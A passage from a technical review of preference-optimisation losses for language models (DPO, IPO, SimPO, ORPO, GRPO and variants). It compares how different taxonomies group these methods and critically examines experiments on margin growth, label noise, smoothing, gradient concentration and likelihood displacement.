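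The distinction appears when there are more than two answers. Suppose the policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 1 per cent, the rejected one 0.1 per cent and thousands of others the rest, and that each answer has its own adjustable score, as in Xu and colleagues' model. SFT raises the preferred answer's score at a rate of 0.99 and lowers every other score in proportion to its probability, so the rejected answer's score falls at a rate of 0.001. At the start of training, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ raises the preferred answer's score at a rate of 0.05 and lowers the rejected answer's at the same rate, which is fifty times as fast as SFT lowers it. In a real network the contrast may be larger, since the two answers often share most of their content and SFT on the preferred answer can then raise the rejected one too.

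Xu and colleagues tested this more directly by multiplying the rejected answer's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0$ the loss no longer pushes the rejected answer down, and $\gamma=1$ is ordinary DPO. They trained on about 11,600 problems from MATH and measured how often the model gave a correct solution a higher probability than an incorrect one. On held-out problems, this accuracy was 66.5 per cent at $\gamma=0$ and 99.5 per cent at $\gamma=0.25$. On the easier GSM8K, it was 95 and 100 per cent respectively.

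Stronger repulsion from the rejected answer didn't reliably help. On fifty hard training examples, accuracy averaged over two or three seeds was 91 per cent at $\gamma=0.25$, 97 at 0.5, 87 at 0.75 and 89 at 1, where single seeds ranged from 82 to 98. Some repulsion clearly beats none on this measure, but the best strength is much less certain. Accuracy here measures ranking, which is what the repulsion acts on.

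### Preference model, regularisation and data

Raheja and Pochhi sort the methods by their preference model, by their regularisation (what keeps the policy from drifting), and by whether the data are fixed (offline) or fresh (online). DPO, SimPO, PPO and GRPO all use the Bradley-Terry preference model but differ in regularisation. The survey lists implicit KL for DPO, a target margin for SimPO, explicit KL for PPO and "group relative" for GRPO. PPO and GRPO are online, and all the other methods in the comparison are offline.

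The preference-model axis distinguishes methods by how they represent preferences, which loss shape and reference model leave out. Plackett-Luce extends Bradley-Terry's single scale to rankings of several answers. Nash learning does not use a scale and instead looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time on average against those of any other policy. This goal still makes sense when preferences form a cycle. The survey also cites a result that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal hidden groups of annotators with different tastes, whatever the loss. Identifying such groups requires rankings of three or more answers.

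Several entries mix the axes that Raheja and Pochhi call orthogonal. IPO's preference model is listed as "squared margin", which is a loss shape, and the same margin appears again under regularisation. IPO's derivation needs no particular preference model. ORPO's odds ratio is likewise a way of scoring answers, not a model of how people choose. Group normalisation rescales rewards and doesn't keep the policy close to any reference. GRPO involves no preference model when a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right.

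The survey also claims that combinations of these choices predict failures. It predicts, for example, that overly strong KL penalties cause mode collapse, in which a model keeps producing the same few answers. But according to its theorem on preference collapse, the policy puts all its probability on a single answer when there is no KL penalty, and in the RLHF objective a stronger penalty keeps the variety of the policy's answers closer to that of the reference model.

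### What ΨPO transforms

Raheja and Pochhi present all these methods as instances of ΨPO, the framework in which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derived IPO. They define the ΨPO loss as the average of $\Psi(\beta h)$, where $\Psi$ is a convex function. Tang and colleagues study the same family of losses.

In ΨPO proper, the function acts on the probability that one answer beats another. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, describe it this way. In the notation used here, the objective is

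$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution from which the opposing answers come. IPO is the case $\Psi(q)=q$. If one chooses the log-odds instead, $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and preferences follow Bradley-Terry, then $\Psi(P(y\succ y'))$ is the difference between the two rewards. The opponent's reward doesn't depend on the policy, so this is the RLHF objective from which DPO follows.

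The correct version explains why unanimous labels give IPO a finite target but not DPO, while the survey's version only restates this difference. If the better of two answers wins with probability $q$, the best relative margin is $(q-\tfrac12)/\tau$ with the identity (IPO) and $\frac1\tau\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ with the log-odds (DPO). As $q$ approaches 1, IPO's margin approaches $1/(2\tau)$ and DPO's goes to infinity.

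The claim that KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO are special cases of ΨPO also fails under the survey's own definition, which requires preference pairs and a reference model. SimPO and ORPO don't use a reference model, and KTO and GRPO don't use preference pairs.

### Algebraic equivalence

A stricter approach is to prove that two losses are the same. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) introduces an algorithm for this, Opal, which breaks a loss into three kinds of operation on the margin between two answers' scores. "Add" adds another score for each answer, such as the reference model's log-probability in DPO. "Reweight" multiplies the margin by a factor, and "Link" applies a function such as the logistic loss.

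Opal can reduce a method to a standard form if every added term is a difference between scores of single answers, the weights do not depend on the pair (though they may depend on the prompt), and the link is strictly monotone. It then merges the operations, shifts the scores so that they sum to zero over all answers, and compares the results. If any of these conditions fails, it outputs a counterexample.

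Of 33 methods, 25 were reducible, and these fell into 14 forms. DPO shares its form with nine other methods, including cDPO and several derived from games between policies, such as SPPO and Nash-MD. The game-derived methods would be far from DPO on Raheja and Pochhi's preference-model axis. SimPO and ORPO share another form, IPO shares one with its online variant, and SLiC has its own. KTO is irreducible because its weights depend on the individual pair, and PPO lies outside the scheme because it has no pairwise margin.

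The GRPO counterexample uses two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. If they are the only answers in the group, their advantages are 1 and −1, a difference of 2. If the group also contains answers with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, the difference between the first two answers' advantages falls to about 0.9. In DPO, the margin between two answers never depends on what else is in the batch.

The groupings among the reducible methods are less secure. A strictly monotone loss always pushes the margin in the same direction, so the monotonicity condition rules out losses with a finite target. IPO's parabola fails this condition, as does cDPO's loss, which turns upwards beyond its target, yet Opal accepts both methods. The criterion for equivalence also differs between the proof and the implementation. In the proof, two methods are equivalent if their scores match, which would group DPO, cDPO and IPO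 together. The implementation also requires their links to match, which would separate all three. The published result fits neither criterion, since it groups DPO with cDPO and leaves IPO apart.

Gaikwad warns that equivalent methods can have gradients of different sizes and converge to different parameters, but he argues that they push in the same direction and share an optimum. DPO and cDPO don't share an optimum, and they can push in opposite directions. At a relative margin of 40, with $\beta=0.1$ and 5 per cent label smoothing, DPO's weight is 0.0018 and cDPO's is −0.0032.

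SimPO and ORPO raise a different problem. Equivalent methods are supposed to put the same answer in a pair ahead. Gaikwad's formula for ORPO uses the probability of a whole answer, which puts the preferred answer ahead by 8 for the trained policy in the running example. SimPO puts it behind by 0.1 per token if the answers have 20 and 25 tokens. With the length-normalised probabilities that ORPO actually uses, both methods put the same answer ahead, but their scores still differ by more than a constant.

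### Losses as logical statements

When Richardson and colleagues set aside the loss curve, $\beta$ and length normalisation, DPO and IPO both reduce to the relative margin. SLiC and a related method called CPO reduce to the policy's own margin. Subtracting the reference margin from CPO's margin gives DPO's.

They then translate each quantity into a statement of logic. The basic propositions are "the preferred answer is valid" and "the rejected answer is valid", and the model's probabilities serve as the probabilities that these are true. Treating the two as independent gives four cases. With the length-normalised probabilities of the running pair, 0.122 and 0.135, they are:

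| Which answers are valid | Probability | ORPO counts it for | CPO counts it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred | 0.106 | Preferred | Preferred |
| Only the rejected | 0.119 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Both | 0.017 | Neither | Both |
| Neither | 0.759 | Neither | Neither |

Each loss is a function of the log of the preferred total over the rejected total. For ORPO this is $\log\frac{0.106}{0.119}$, the log odds ratio. For CPO, including the case where both answers are valid brings the totals back to 0.122 and 0.135, so the result is the ordinary margin. Both losses are based on the statement that if the rejected answer is valid, so is the preferred one. They differ only in how they treat the case where both are valid, and on this pair they are nearly equal, at 0.75 for ORPO and 0.74 for CPO with $\beta=1$.

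Logic also orders some losses by strictness. "The preferred answer is valid and the rejected one is not" implies "if the rejected answer is valid, so is the preferred one". Every case that satisfies the first statement also satisfies the second, so the second is at least as probable and its loss is never higher. On the running pair, the losses are 2.25 and 0.13 respectively. Richardson and colleagues show that such relations arrange possible losses in a huge lattice. With two answers and two models there are 16 cases, and a loss may count each case for the preferred answer, the rejected one, both or neither, which gives $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, possibilities.

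Their treatment of SimPO makes the distinction between methods with and without a reference model less clear. SimPO subtracts a constant $\gamma$ where DPO subtracts the reference margin, so one can read it as DPO with an imaginary reference model that favours the preferred answer by $\gamma$ on every pair. No single model can do this if the data contain A over B, B over C and A over C, because the first two margins imply a margin of $2\gamma$ for the third pair, not $\gamma$. The imaginary reference also lacks the information about where the policy started that a real one provides.

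Since the logical scheme leaves out the loss curve, it cannot tell a saturating loss from a non-saturating one. Richardson and colleagues also analyse ORPO and SLiC without their supervised terms, although ORPO's supplies most of the upward push on the preferred answer in the running pair. The schemes divide even the best-known methods quite differently:

| Basis of comparison | DPO and IPO | DPO and SimPO | SimPO and ORPO |
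|---|---|---|---|
| Finite target | Different | Same | Same |
| Reference model | Same | Different | Same |
| Pushing answers down | Same | Same | Same |
| Raheja and Pochhi's preference model | Different | Same | Different |
| Gaikwad's standard form | Different | Different | Same |
| Richardson and colleagues' core quantity | Same | Different | Different |

Much of this disagreement is harmless because the schemes compare different parts of a method. But calling two methods "the same" means little without specifying what they share.

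### Which answers the judges compare

Two runs with the same loss, reference model and judges can have different optima because they compare different answers. Raheja and Pochhi's data axis separates fixed from fresh data. Chen and colleagues study the distribution $\mu$ that the compared answers come from and find that it matters within each category.

Their starting point is IPO's optimum for a prompt with many possible answers. Up to a constant, each answer's log-ratio to the reference model is its average probability of winning, divided by $\tau$:

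$$\log\frac{\pi^*(i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)}=\frac1\tau\sum_j\mu_j\,P(i\succ j)+\text{const}$$

The average is over the opponents in the data. Suppose that A beats B 55 per cent of the time and C 60 per cent of the time, while B beats C 95 per cent of the time. A is preferred to both other answers, but if all three are sampled equally often, its average is 0.55 and B's is 0.63, because B beats C so often. With $\tau=0.1$ and a reference model that gives all three answers equal probability, IPO then makes B about 2.3 times as probable as A. If instead 90 per cent of the sampled answers are A and the rest are split evenly between B and C, IPO makes A 1.35 times as probable as B.

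Chen and colleagues prove that when one answer beats all others, no fixed way of sampling guarantees that IPO will rank it first. But for any given set of preferences with such an answer, some way of sampling does. Sampling doesn't change the order when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning the preference for the first answer over the third is at least as strong as the preference for the first over the second or the second over the third. Bradley-Terry preferences have this property, unlike those in the example above.

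Even then, sampling changes how far apart the answers end up. Suppose there are two good answers, one of which beats the other 73 per cent of the time, and eight bad ones that always lose to both. If all ten appear equally often, the good answers have nearly the same average win rate, and at $\tau=0.1$ IPO makes the better one 1.6 times as probable as the other. If the data contain only the two good answers, the factor is 10. A strong model that generates its own training answers will tend towards the second situation. So IPO's target of 5 at $\tau=0.1$ holds for a pair on its own, but in a larger set the gap between any two answers is a compromise that depends on which other answers the judges saw.

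The effects compound when developers repeat the process, with the trained model supplying new answers and perhaps a new reference. With two answers and a unanimous preference, each round of IPO adds 5 to the margin relative to the latest reference. If the reference is always the previous round's policy, IPO's finite target no longer caps the total margin, which grows without limit. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for preferences that satisfy a slightly stricter form of strong transitivity. They show that with a fully refreshed reference, the policy collapses onto the single best answer. A partly fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still become arbitrarily concentrated if the KL penalty is weak and the policy generates much of its own training data.

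When preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that $\tau=0.1$ and that the reference is halfway, in log-probability, between the current policy and a fixed uniform one. Some of the sampled answers come from the current policy and the rest from a uniform distribution. By Chen and colleagues' condition, a policy that starts near equal probabilities oscillates if more than half of the sampled answers are its own. They find similar behaviour for DPO.

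Their experiments apply these update formulas to small preference tables, each covering four answers and built from human ratings in Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset. Stronger updates, more self-generated data and a more freely moving reference all increased oscillation in the 118 cyclic tables and concentration in the 4,924 strongly transitive ones. No language model was trained, and the cycles are partly due to how the tables were built, since each pair of answers was compared on a single quality, such as helpfulness, chosen at random for that pair.

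## Do preference margins grow in training as the loss shape predicts?

Xu and colleagues tested their margin equations on real models. In the main experiment they trained the open model Qwen3-8B on 500 problems from MATH, each with a verified correct and an incorrect solution. They used LoRA of rank 64 in every linear layer, which freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They optimised with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The learning rate rose to 0.00002 over the first 50 steps, then fell along a cosine curve. Each step used four pairs, so a run of 2,000 steps went through the data 16 times. With $\beta=\tau=0.1$, the margin should settle at 5 under IPO and keep changing under DPO.

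By step 2,000, DPO's margin had reached 1,540 and IPO's was hovering near 5. The same contrast appeared on other data and in six other models:

| Training run | DPO margin | IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 500 MATH problems | 1,540 | about 5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 11,600 MATH problems | 465 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, 7,000 GSM8K problems | 257 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 374 programming tasks (MBPP) | 160 | 1.1 |
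| Qwen3-8B, 30 competition problems (AIME) | 15 | −0.3 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 629 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 579 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 504 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 367 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 305 | 5.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 204 | 0.5 |

DPO's margin varies widely with the random seed. At step 1,000 of the main experiment, four seeds gave margins of 785, 2,219, 152 and 348 with DPO, and 4.9, 6.0, 4.9 and 7.1 with IPO. Even the smallest DPO margin is about twenty times the largest IPO margin, so the gap between the two losses is clear despite this variation.

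AIME is the exception. Xu and colleagues attribute its small margins to the difficulty of the problems, none of which the starting model could solve, but their equations have no term for difficulty. An offline loss needs only the probabilities of recorded answers, and 3,000 steps on thirty problems amount to some 400 passes through the data, which should be enough to widen the margin between the two answers substantially.

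### How close IPO comes to its target

IPO's margin stays small everywhere, but it often misses 5 by a wide margin in relative terms. Xu and colleagues also varied $\tau$ on the 500 problems:

| τ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted margin | 50 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Measured margin | 45.9 | 26.2 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.9 |

The measured values broadly follow $1/(2\tau)$, with an average error of 33 per cent. Interference between pairs and noise from a small set of tracked examples are more likely causes of the error than too little training. Xu and colleagues suggest that the run at $\tau=0.01$ fell short because 1,000 steps were too few. But that run missed by only 8 per cent, while the run at $\tau=0.1$ missed by 34 per cent, even though the scaled loss should converge a hundred times faster there.

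Another problem is that IPO's target of 5 applies to the relative margin, whereas Xu and colleagues define the margin they track as the policy's own. If the table above contains the policy's own margins, the target for each pair is 5 plus its reference margin, and an average of 0.4 could be exactly right. Some of their DPO runs start from margins of 80 to 106, which also suggests that these are the policy's own margins, because a relative margin is zero before training. Without the reference margins, we can't tell how large IPO's errors are.

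### Is DPO's growth logarithmic?

A margin that keeps rising doesn't have to rise logarithmically. Xu and colleagues fitted the solution of their DPO equation to the main run, and the curve accounts for 85 per cent of the variation ($R^2 = 0.85$). Many other curves that flatten over time would fit about as well, and the cosine schedule alone makes a curve flatten because late steps are smaller.

They compared logarithmic and linear fits only in some shorter runs with several answers per prompt. The logarithmic fit was better with 4 and 16 answers, and the linear fit was better with 8. Each run had only six measurements, and they call the result inconclusive. They report no fit for the run with two answers, the case the equation describes. In that run the margin rose from 11 at step 50 to 156 at step 300, a fourteenfold increase for six times as many steps. This growth is hardly logarithmic,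 although the slow start of the learning rate explains some of it.

A much longer experiment does show a slowdown. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a DPO run of 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) with GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue preference dataset. The policy's average margin was 11.7 after one epoch, 54.0 after 100 and 128.6 after 1,000. It therefore rose by about 42 over the 99 epochs after the first, and by about 75 over the last 900. Growth slowed a great deal but didn't stop, and three measurements are too few to tell whether it was logarithmic or followed, say, a square root.

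The optimiser also gives a theoretical reason to doubt logarithmic growth. Under plain gradient descent, the growth of DPO's margin slows because the gradient weight $w(h)$ shrinks. Adam divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size, which can cancel this effect. If the whole gradient and the estimate both shrink by a factor of a thousand, the step stays as large as before and the margin grows at a constant speed.

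*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves a version of this for linear classifiers with the logistic loss on linearly separable data. The loss falls at least exponentially in the sum of the learning rates. The logistic loss is roughly $e^{-\text{margin}}$ when the margin is large, so the smallest margin grows at least in proportion to that sum.

The proof leaves out Adam's stability constant, which prevents division by zero and is $10^{-8}$ by default. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) includes it. While gradients are large compared with the constant, Adam's steps depend mainly on the signs of the gradient's components. Once gradients are much smaller than the constant, it dominates the denominator, Adam behaves like ordinary gradient descent, and the parameters' further movement grows logarithmically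 with the summed learning rate. For a single DPO pair at $\beta=0.1$, the weight drops to $10^{-8}$ at a relative margin of about 160, so Adam's behaviour changes around that margin if the components of $\nabla_\theta h$ are near 1 in size.

Neither result applies to language models. Adam's running estimate usually averages over about the last thousand steps, so in a run of 2,000 steps it can cancel only part of a fast decay in the gradient. Xu and colleagues treat Adam as a change in the speed of time and accept that it alters the rate, but they still expect growth to be slower than linear. Their argument shows, for one pair, that Adam can't turn unbounded growth into convergence. It doesn't rule out linear growth, because a positive factor that grows as the gradient shrinks can make the curve straight.

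### Reversed labels

Label noise gives the theory a harder test, because DPO's margin should now come to rest at $\frac1\beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. Xu and colleagues reversed 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the labels in the 500-problem set. The clean run ended at 1,041. To compare the noisy runs with the formula, they replaced $\beta$ by an "effective" value, $\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}=\beta/4.4$, which they say they fitted to the clean run:

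| DPO margin with reversed labels | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with β = 0.1 | 29 | 22 | 14 |
| Formula with β/4.4 | 130 | 97 | 61 |
| Measured | 114 | 97 | 64 |

Reversing 5 per cent of the labels cut the final margin to about a ninth. On other datasets, reversing 10 per cent cut DPO's margin from 465 to 44 (the full MATH set), from 257 to 41 (GSM8K) and from 160 to 46 (MBPP), while IPO's changed by less than 1.5 on each. One clean seed of the main experiment ended at 152, not far above the noisy run's 114, so a single comparison would prove little, but agreement across four datasets is more persuasive.

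The theory also predicts that noise changes IPO's target but not its rate of convergence. Ten per cent noise should lower the target from 5 to 4, too small a change to detect when results range from 4.9 to 7.1 across seeds alone. Xu and colleagues report no measured rates, so the data support only the claim that "IPO barely changes".

### What the fitted constant can and cannot confirm

The last two rows appear to match well, but there is a problem with the constant used to produce the match. With that one constant, all three predictions are within about 14 per cent of the measurements. The formula also gets part of the pattern right without any fitting. It predicts that the margin falls by 53 per cent between 5 and 20 per cent noise, and the measured fall was 44 per cent.

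Xu and colleagues define $\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}$ as a pair's measured speed divided by $\sigma(-\beta h)$. It collects everything that the equation for an isolated pair leaves out: the effect of other pairs that share the same parameters, the finite size of training steps, and Adam's rescaling. With this definition, the equation for a clean pair is

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}\,\sigma(-\beta h)$$

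and averaging over reversed labels gives

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-\beta h)-\varepsilon\,\sigma(\beta h)\big]$$

The bracket is zero at $h=\frac1\beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ whatever $\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is, so a constant that only changes the speed can't change the margin's resting point. But the noise test replaces the $\beta$ in this formula with $\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}$, which moves the resting point from 29 to 130. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that interference between pairs can move a resting point but Adam alone can't. The factor of 4.4 therefore mainly reflects interference, which their theory doesn't calculate.

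The value is also hard to reconcile with the clean run it supposedly comes from. Under the logarithmic law with $\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}$ in the exponent, a margin can grow by at most $44\times\log2000\approx334$ between step 1 and step 2,000. To end at 1,540, the margin would have had to exceed 1,200 after the first step. Accounting for the learning rate's slow start lowers this to a little over 1,000, which is still absurdly large.

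The constant also does not carry over reliably from one dataset to another. For full-scale data Xu and colleagues use $\beta/1.9$, which gives 42 at 10 per cent noise, close to the 44 measured on MATH and the 41 on GSM8K. They attribute the change from 4.4 to 1.9 to the number of examples. By that explanation MBPP, which has only 374 tasks, should have a factor near 4.4 and a margin near 97, but the measured margin was 46. They say that predicting the constant in advance remains an open problem. So far, the noise experiments support the claim that reversed labels limit DPO's margin, but they do not confirm the formula for the exact value at which it settles.

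### The smoothing sweep and its units

Label smoothing should produce a resting point by design. To check this, Xu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with TPO-S, their smoothed version of SimPO, for 5,000 steps on UltraFeedback:

| Smoothing ε | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting point from the formula | 46 | 35 | 29 | 22 | 14 |
| Final margin | 1,605 | 1,264 | 832 | 455 | 341 |

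The margins fall as smoothing increases, in the predicted order. Five unrelated numbers would fall in this order once in 120 times, so the ordering is decent evidence of some effect, even with one seed per setting. But Xu and colleagues report that the measured margins are 25 to 35 times the formula's values (the printed numbers give 21 to 36), and they attribute this to a much smaller $\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}$ on this larger dataset. That explanation runs against their scaling trend, although they call it consistent. The fitted $\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}$ rose from $\beta/4.4$ to $\beta/1.9$ as the data grew, but it would have to fall to around $\beta/30$ to explain these margins.

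A simpler explanation is that the units differ. TPO-S's resting point is a difference per token, but it is unclear from the appendices whether the final margins are per token or totals over whole answers. They are almost certainly totals, because a per-token difference of 832 would mean that the average token of one answer was $e^{832}$ times as probable as that of the other, which is hardly possible for a working language model.

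Dividing by length then reverses the conclusion. For answers of 200 tokens, a total of 832 is a difference of about 4 per token, far below the resting point of about 30 (29 plus the offset of 0.5). A total of 832 would reach that point only if the answers averaged fewer than 30 tokens, and UltraFeedback's answers are typically much longer. On this reading, none of the five runs came close to its resting point, so none can show that the margin stops there. Smoothing would still have weakened the push as the margin grew. The initial push at $\varepsilon=0.01$ is about 1.6 times that at $\varepsilon=0.2$, which fits the order of the results but seems too little to produce a nearly fivefold difference in margins.

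The comparison with unsmoothed SimPO is also inconclusive. Xu and colleagues report that the unsmoothed margin passed 500 and was still growing, but three of the smoothed runs ended well above 500. A margin's final value doesn't show whether it has a limit; one would need to see the margin level off, or start above the limit and come down.

Smoothing isn't quite the same thing as allowing for wrong labels, which makes its resting point partly a matter of choice. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong, the probability of seeing the recorded label is $(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\beta h)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, and the exact loss is the negative logarithm of this sum. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) shows that the smoothed loss of cDPO is an upper bound on the exact one. Differentiating the exact loss gives

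$$w(h)=\frac{\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\beta h)\,\sigma(-\beta h)}{\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\beta h)}$$

which is positive at every margin when $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$. A pair with a single label would have no resting point under this loss. cDPO has one because it averages the two logarithms instead of taking the logarithm of the average.

### How hard pairs take over the gradient

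The measurements so far are averages over many pairs, and the pairs don't develop independently. If $N$ pairs share the model's parameters, then under gradient descent the relative margin of pair $j$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh_j}{dt}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(h_i)\;\nabla_\theta h_j\cdot\nabla_\theta h_i$$

Every pair contributes in proportion to its gradient weight, and the dot product determines whether the contribution raises or lowers pair $j$'s margin. Suppose that DPO with $\beta=0.1$ has brought 90 out of 100 pairs to a relative margin of 100 and left ten near zero. The ten hard pairs have weights of about 0.05 each, and the easy ones about 0.000005. The hard pairs supply 99.9 per cent of the total weight, so changes in the easy pairs' margins depend almost entirely on the hard pairs.

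This helps to explain how an average margin of 1,540 can arise. A pair at that margin has a weight of around $10^{-68}$, effectively zero, so training on other pairs must have raised its margin, with help from Adam's rescaling. Xu and colleagues also found that DPO's gradient norm averaged about 20 over the 2,000 steps, compared with 1.5 for supervised fine-tuning, so many pairs must have kept producing large gradients. Mislabelled pairs can also affect the margins of other pairs. If the model treats a mislabelled pair like the others and gives its labelled answers a relative margin of −100, the pair has a weight of almost 0.1, about 20,000 times that of a correctly labelled pair at +100. A few wrong labels can therefore hold down the average margin without any fitted constant.

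If the hard pairs' gradients point against an easy pair, its margin can fall again. Xu and colleagues looked for such reversals in their experiment on the strength of the push against the rejected answer, $\gamma$, where $\gamma=1$ is ordinary DPO. A larger $\gamma$ should widen the margins of learned pairs sooner and so concentrate the gradient on hard ones faster. They followed 50 training examples and counted a collapse whenever a margin rose above 100 and then dropped below it:

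| Strength of push γ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapses out of 50, MATH | 1 | 47 | 9 | 34 | 45 | 42 | 43 | 4 |
| Final margin, MATH | 58 | 278 | 493 | 864 | 398 | 304 | 249 | 1,067 |
| Collapses out of 50, GSM8K | 0 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Margins fall during training, sometimes in nearly every tracked example, which the one-pair equation can't produce. But the number of collapses doesn't rise steadily with $\gamma$. Xu and colleagues describe a valley at 0.7 to 0.8, although the highest count is at 0.25. They also report no collapse on GSM8K, although 44 of 50 examples collapsed there at the same setting. Collapses don't reliably predict ranking errors either. At $\gamma=0.6$ there were 34 collapses, yet the model still ranked all 50 examples correctly at the end of training.

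In three other models, accuracy fell steadily as the push grew stronger. As $\gamma$ rose from 0.25 to 0.75 to 1, accuracy fell from 98 to 88 to 83 per cent in Mistral-7B, from 96 to 92 to 88 in DeepSeek-R1, and from 88 to 83 to 82 in Qwen3-4B. This fits the idea that a stronger push concentrates the gradient too much, but it differs from the main model, where accuracy fell and then rose again.

The proposed explanation for where collapses end is even weaker. It implies that a pair whose margin is falling should recover once its weight becomes large again, at a relative margin of roughly $1/\beta=10$. But Xu and colleagues observed a floor near 150, where the pair's weight is still only about 0.00000003, so something other than the pair's own gradient must stop the fall there.

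Loss shape also affects how strongly training corrects hard pairs. DPO's gradient weight never exceeds $\beta$, however badly the policy ranks a pair, while IPO's keeps growing with distance from the target margin. With $\beta=\tau=0.1$ and a relative margin of −50, DPO's weight is about twice its starting value and IPO's is eleven times.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) tested this difference on models with limited capacity. Over five seeds, DPO stalled at 71.6 per cent accuracy, while IPO reached 94.5 per cent, though slowly. A hinge loss with a cubic penalty, whose gradient grows even faster with the error, reached 99.7 per cent. This is independent evidence that the shape of a loss affects what a model learns, but the experiment was designed to make large errors matter. With noisy labels, a steep penalty would give the most weight to mislabelled pairs.

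### Which pairs still provide a useful gradient?

A pair with a large gradient isn't necessarily a good one to train on. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, studied this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a smaller open model, and 4,134 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. If $m$ is the margin as it enters the logistic loss ($\beta h$ for DPO) and $p=\sigma(m)$ is the policy's confidence in the right order, the slope of the loss has size $1-p$ and its curvature is $p(1-p)$. They define a pair's gradient utility as the squared slope divided by the curvature,

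$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that avoids division by zero. The measure is close to zero for pairs the policy already ranks confidently and highest for those it confidently gets wrong.

When all the pairs were scored at steps 50, 150 and 250, the rank correlation between the early and late scores was below 0.5, so the pairs that were most informative at the beginning were often not the most informative later. A saturating loss should produce this change because different pairs gain margin at different speeds. A list of hard pairs drawn up before training therefore soon goes out of date.

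Large gradients can also make training unstable. Wu and colleagues measured how sharply the loss curves along each pair's own gradient in the full parameter space. They defined a spike as a step at which the gradient norm was more than twice its recent median. Pairs in the top quarter for curvature coincided with a spike in 21 per cent of their steps, compared with 5 per cent for the pairs kept by SAGE, their selection method.

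SAGE rescores a pool of candidates every 25 steps and trains only on the highest scorers. The share it keeps falls from 100 per cent to 40 per cent by the end of training. Over five seeds, average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was 37.3 per cent, compared with 36.1 per cent for training on everything and 35.3 per cent for a random subset of the same size. The gain is small but statistically reliable ($p\approx0.008$).

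It is less clear that curvature is the reason. For a single margin, the utility formula and the squared slope alone both always fall as $p$ rises, so ranking pairs by either would give the same order. But SAGE's actual score adds one term for each of the two answers and divides by length, so removing the curvature term can change which pairs it selects. Wu and colleagues found that removing it lowered scores by 2.9 points on each of two harder benchmarks, in single runs.

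They also used noise-contrastive alignment (NCA) instead of DPO. NCA pushes the implicit reward of each answer both up and down, with different weights, and for fixed weights that reward has a finite equilibrium. Their results therefore show that useful gradients shift from pair to pair under a related logistic loss, but are weaker evidence of how quickly this happens under DPO.

The predictions that need no fitting have done best: IPO's margin stays small, DPO's keeps growing on clean labels, reversed labels keep it smaller, and pairs with large margins stop contributing. The logarithmic rate and DPO's exact resting point depend on fitted constants. Varying $\beta$ would test the resting point more sharply, because it should halve when $\beta$ doubles. Xu and colleagues report noise experiments only at $\beta=0.1$, and with a single value of $\beta$, a fitted factor can hide almost any error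 in scale.

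## Why can the preferred answer become less likely as the margin grows?

A margin is a difference, so it can grow while both of its terms fall, as it did in the running example. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the preferred answer's probability.

The two-answer equations of Xu and colleagues can't show the preferred answer becoming less likely as the margin grows, because with two answers, one loses probability only if the other gains it. Their formula for more than two answers can't show it either, because it moves probability directly from the rejected answer to the preferred one.

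### Three answers and a shared feature

Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with some harmful statement, and the only possible answers are "No", "Never" and "Yes". The dataset labels "No" as preferred to "Never" and doesn't include "Yes". The model starts with probabilities of 0.6 for "No", 0.2 for "Never" and 0.2 for "Yes".

If each answer had its own adjustable score, training would raise the score of "No" and lower that of "Never" by the same amount. The log-probability of "No" would then rise at a rate proportional to $1-0.6+0.2=0.6$. This rate is never negative, whatever the starting probabilities, so a third answer isn't enough to produce displacement.

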